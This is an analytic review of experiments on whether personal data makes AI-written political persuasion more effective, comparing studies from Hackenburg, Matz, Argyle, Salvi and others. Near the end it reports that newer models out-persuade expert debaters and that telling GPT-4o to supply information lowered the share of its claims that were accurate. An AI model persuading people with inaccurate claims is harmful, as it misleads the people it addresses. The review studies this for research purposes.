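Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 at most nine basic facts about a reader, and each reader saw one short text. In October 2024, the American business school researchers Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a letter to PNAS that this was a weak test of tailoring. According to the reply by Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages and that a null result was "expected" from "simple sociodemographics", as opposed to the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research.

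Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point but defended their use of demographics, saying that these shape political attitudes and are available to campaigns. They also noted that several of the studies their critics cited had not directly measured attitude change. But they acknowledged that microtargeting might need "richer data" than many people had expected.

In an interview that he and Margetts gave to their institute that June, Hackenburg had sounded more doubtful about richer data. He said that if basic facts brought no benefit, more intimate data such as personality or browsing history probably would not help much. He expected more from long conversations. Later experiments bear on both predictions.

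### Psychological data

The critics had their own evidence in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports seven small experiments, with 1,788 people in total, that used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write messages for people with particular psychological traits. Most of the messages advertised products such as iPhones. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

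For the political experiments, ChatGPT wrote five speeches supporting climate action, each appealing to a different moral value, such as fairness or loyalty. In one experiment, 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but the researchers found no such pattern for care or purity. The significant effects were modest, with someone one standard deviation higher on the value giving the matching speech about 0.2 standard deviations more points.

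In another experiment, 196 people said how much they would donate, up to $100, to the politician behind each speech. People one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more to politicians who appealed to care and fairness, relative to other politicians. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 320 people each read only one of two speeches. Readers rated a speech as more persuasive when it matched their ideology, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would donate.

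These results don't contradict the 2024 null result, because Matz and colleagues asked people to rate speeches and name hypothetical donations, and did not test whether anyone's support for climate action changed. They also compared speeches that suited the reader with speeches that suited someone else, so, as they acknowledge, a difference could mean that matching helps or that mismatching hurts. The comparison of accurate with false targeting has the same ambiguity.

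Only their last experiment compared tailored messages with generic ones, and it used product advertisements. Among 297 people, tailored advertisements for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and raised the amount people said they would pay by $117. Tailored advertisements for sneakers brought no significant gain.

The two donation experiments also matched speeches to readers by political ideology, which was one of the ten attributes in the 2024 experiment, so they can't show that psychological data succeed where ordinary political data fail. They may show that a model tailors better when researchers tell it which moral value to appeal to than when it has to work out an approach from a list of facts. Similarly, when Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it tended to write one sentence for each, so they used only the reader's most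 distinctive trait.

Simchon and colleagues tested political advertisements on larger British samples, about 800 people for each of two models. They too asked how persuasive the advertisements seemed, and compared better matches with worse ones. In two further studies, of 440 and 804 people, they used real Facebook advertisements that had not been rewritten by a model. Matching had more than twice as large an effect in these studies as it did with ChatGPT's versions (coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08, against −0.03), so automation had not yet made the tailoring stronger.

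Simchon and colleagues estimated that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But they counted anyone who rated an advertisement above the middle of the scale as persuaded. They defend using such ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation leaves more than 80 percent of the variation in attitudes unexplained, so the figure of 2,490 is a poor guide to how many votes would change.

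A 2026 review by the same critics, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, proposes classifying studies by the personal data they use, the complexity of the tailoring and the way people receive the message. This is a sensible way to approach the disagreement, since the studies above differ from the 2024 experiment on all three. They also differ in what they measured, which may matter just as much.

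### A second test with GPT-4

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured attitudes directly, both before and after GPT-4 tried to change them. They ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on controversial topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view in one of four ways:

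- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's background, including income, religion, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind.

The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but it did not. Most approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes.

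This is good support for the 2024 result, from a different team using the same model and similar data. Only about 310 people in each experiment read each type of message, but measuring attitudes beforehand made the comparison more precise. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. A smaller gain could still be worthwhile, since the whole effect is only 2.5 to 4 points.

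To see how tailoring had changed the messages, they also had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence, and compared the summaries. The tailored and generic texts differed in presentation, but their main arguments overlapped heavily. GPT-4 seems to have given most people the same argument in different words. That fits Teeny and Matz's complaint about weak personalization, but a good persuader would also do this if the same argument worked best on everyone.

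The experiments provide less evidence about tailoring in conversation. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 the participant's background data in every conversation where it argued its case, so they had no version without the data for comparison.

### Personal data in a debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did include versions with and without personal information. They recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. The researchers assigned each participant a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after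 the debate.

The best-known result is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 percent (95 percent interval 26.0 to 160.7). This compares GPT-4 with data to *people without data*, so it combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. The full set of comparisons is:

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a person without data | P |
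|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | 0.30 |
| Person with data | −15.7% | 0.38 |

Dividing the first result by the second (1.812 by 1.219) gives the effect of the data on GPT-4, an increase in the odds of about 49 percent. Salvi and colleagues report a P-value of 0.04 for this comparison, which implies a 95 percent interval from about 2 percent to more than 100 percent, so the gain could be trivial or very large. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, because smaller estimates would not have been significant.

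Salvi and colleagues' result still counts against the simple claim that demographics are useless. In their debates, GPT-4 had fewer attributes to work with than in the 2024 experiment, and no psychological ones. They found no meaningful difference in its style with and without the data, and suspect that the data changed which issues it raised.

A formal debate is also an unusual setting for persuasion. Participants had to argue for a side they might not believe in, and in every condition except GPT-4 with data they tended to move further toward that side. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right point may have mattered more than in a longer text.

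### A much larger test of conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the use of personal data on a far larger scale. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, then rated it again.

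The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

- **Prompting.** They gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which included personal data. The data covered the rating and explanation, along with nine items such as age, party, confidence in the attitude and how much the issue mattered to the participant.
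- **Reward modeling.** They trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn it chose from at least 12 candidate replies, with or without the same personal data. In this method the data helped to select a reply, much as Tappin and his co-authors had used data to select videos.

Participants' explanations addressed a weakness of demographic targeting, because the model could read why each person held their view. But averaged over all three methods, personalization added only 0.43 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64). It added less than 1 point in every method and study. Other changes had much larger effects:

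| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward modeling on open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a static message | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The gain from instructions is relative to a basic prompt that told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried moral reframing, in which the model appeals to the audience's core values. This approach, which resembles the climate speeches by Matz and colleagues, did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

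A gain of 0.43 points falls within the 2024 experiment's approximate interval of −3.6 to +0.9, and the experiment was unlikely to detect it. With a standard error of about 1.1 points, a test would find a true gain of that size significant only about 7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if there were no difference. Hackenburg and Margetts would have needed about 50 times as many participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

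If the true standard error in 2024 was closer to 0.6, as the results for individual issues suggest, the interval would end just below zero and exclude 0.43. Tailoring would then have made messages slightly less persuasive on those four issues, but slightly more persuasive across the 707 in the later experiments. The two studies also differ in country, model and format, so their effects need not match.

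Hackenburg was therefore partly right in 2024. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage, but their study had far fewer participants and its conversations lasted six turns. Personal data helped in conversation, but the gain was less than 5 percent of the average persuasive effect, which was 9.4 points. His doubts about intimate data have held up for people's stated reasons and priorities, but these experiments did not test personality or browsing history.

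The 0.43 estimate is much better evidence than the debate result for the average effect of personal data in conversation, because it comes from many more people, issues and models, including some considerably stronger than GPT-4. Personal data could still help more in short debates.

### Newer models

More recent experiments are similar to the 2024 comparison but don't repeat it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measures attitudes on ten political topics before and after people read a model's argument. But all its persuasive texts are personalized, and only the control group reads neutral texts, so the experiment can show whether some versions of a model persuade better than others, but not what personalization adds.

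Caffier and colleagues compared tailored and generic texts by GPT-4.5 and found a gain from tailoring in their second experiment. But their texts were appeals for cancer charities, and someone deciding which charity should get a few cents may respond to tailoring differently than someone with a settled view on NATO.

The evidence that newer models persuade people in general is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, in experiments with 6,923 people. On British policy issues, the models moved attitudes by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. After they practiced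 against the AI, it still led by 4.1 points.

The researchers told the models to supply information, the approach that had worked best in 2025. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

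Making many claims may partly replace targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one of several explanations, that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to reach the argument to which a particular person is most receptive. Predicting which argument will work is then less important for a model that can offer dozens of them. If this is right, personal data should help most when a message has room for only one or two points, as in the debates in the study by Salvi and colleagues, and less in the 200-word messages of the 2024 experiment, which had room for several.

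In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, telling the newer version of GPT-4o to use information reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy issues rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, talking with a model had increased giving by 21.3 percent of a £1 bonus compared with a control conversation, and talking with a professional canvasser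 had increased it by 6.6 percent. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. All of these participants had agreed to join a paid study, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, an amount of attention that a campaign would struggle to get from most voters.
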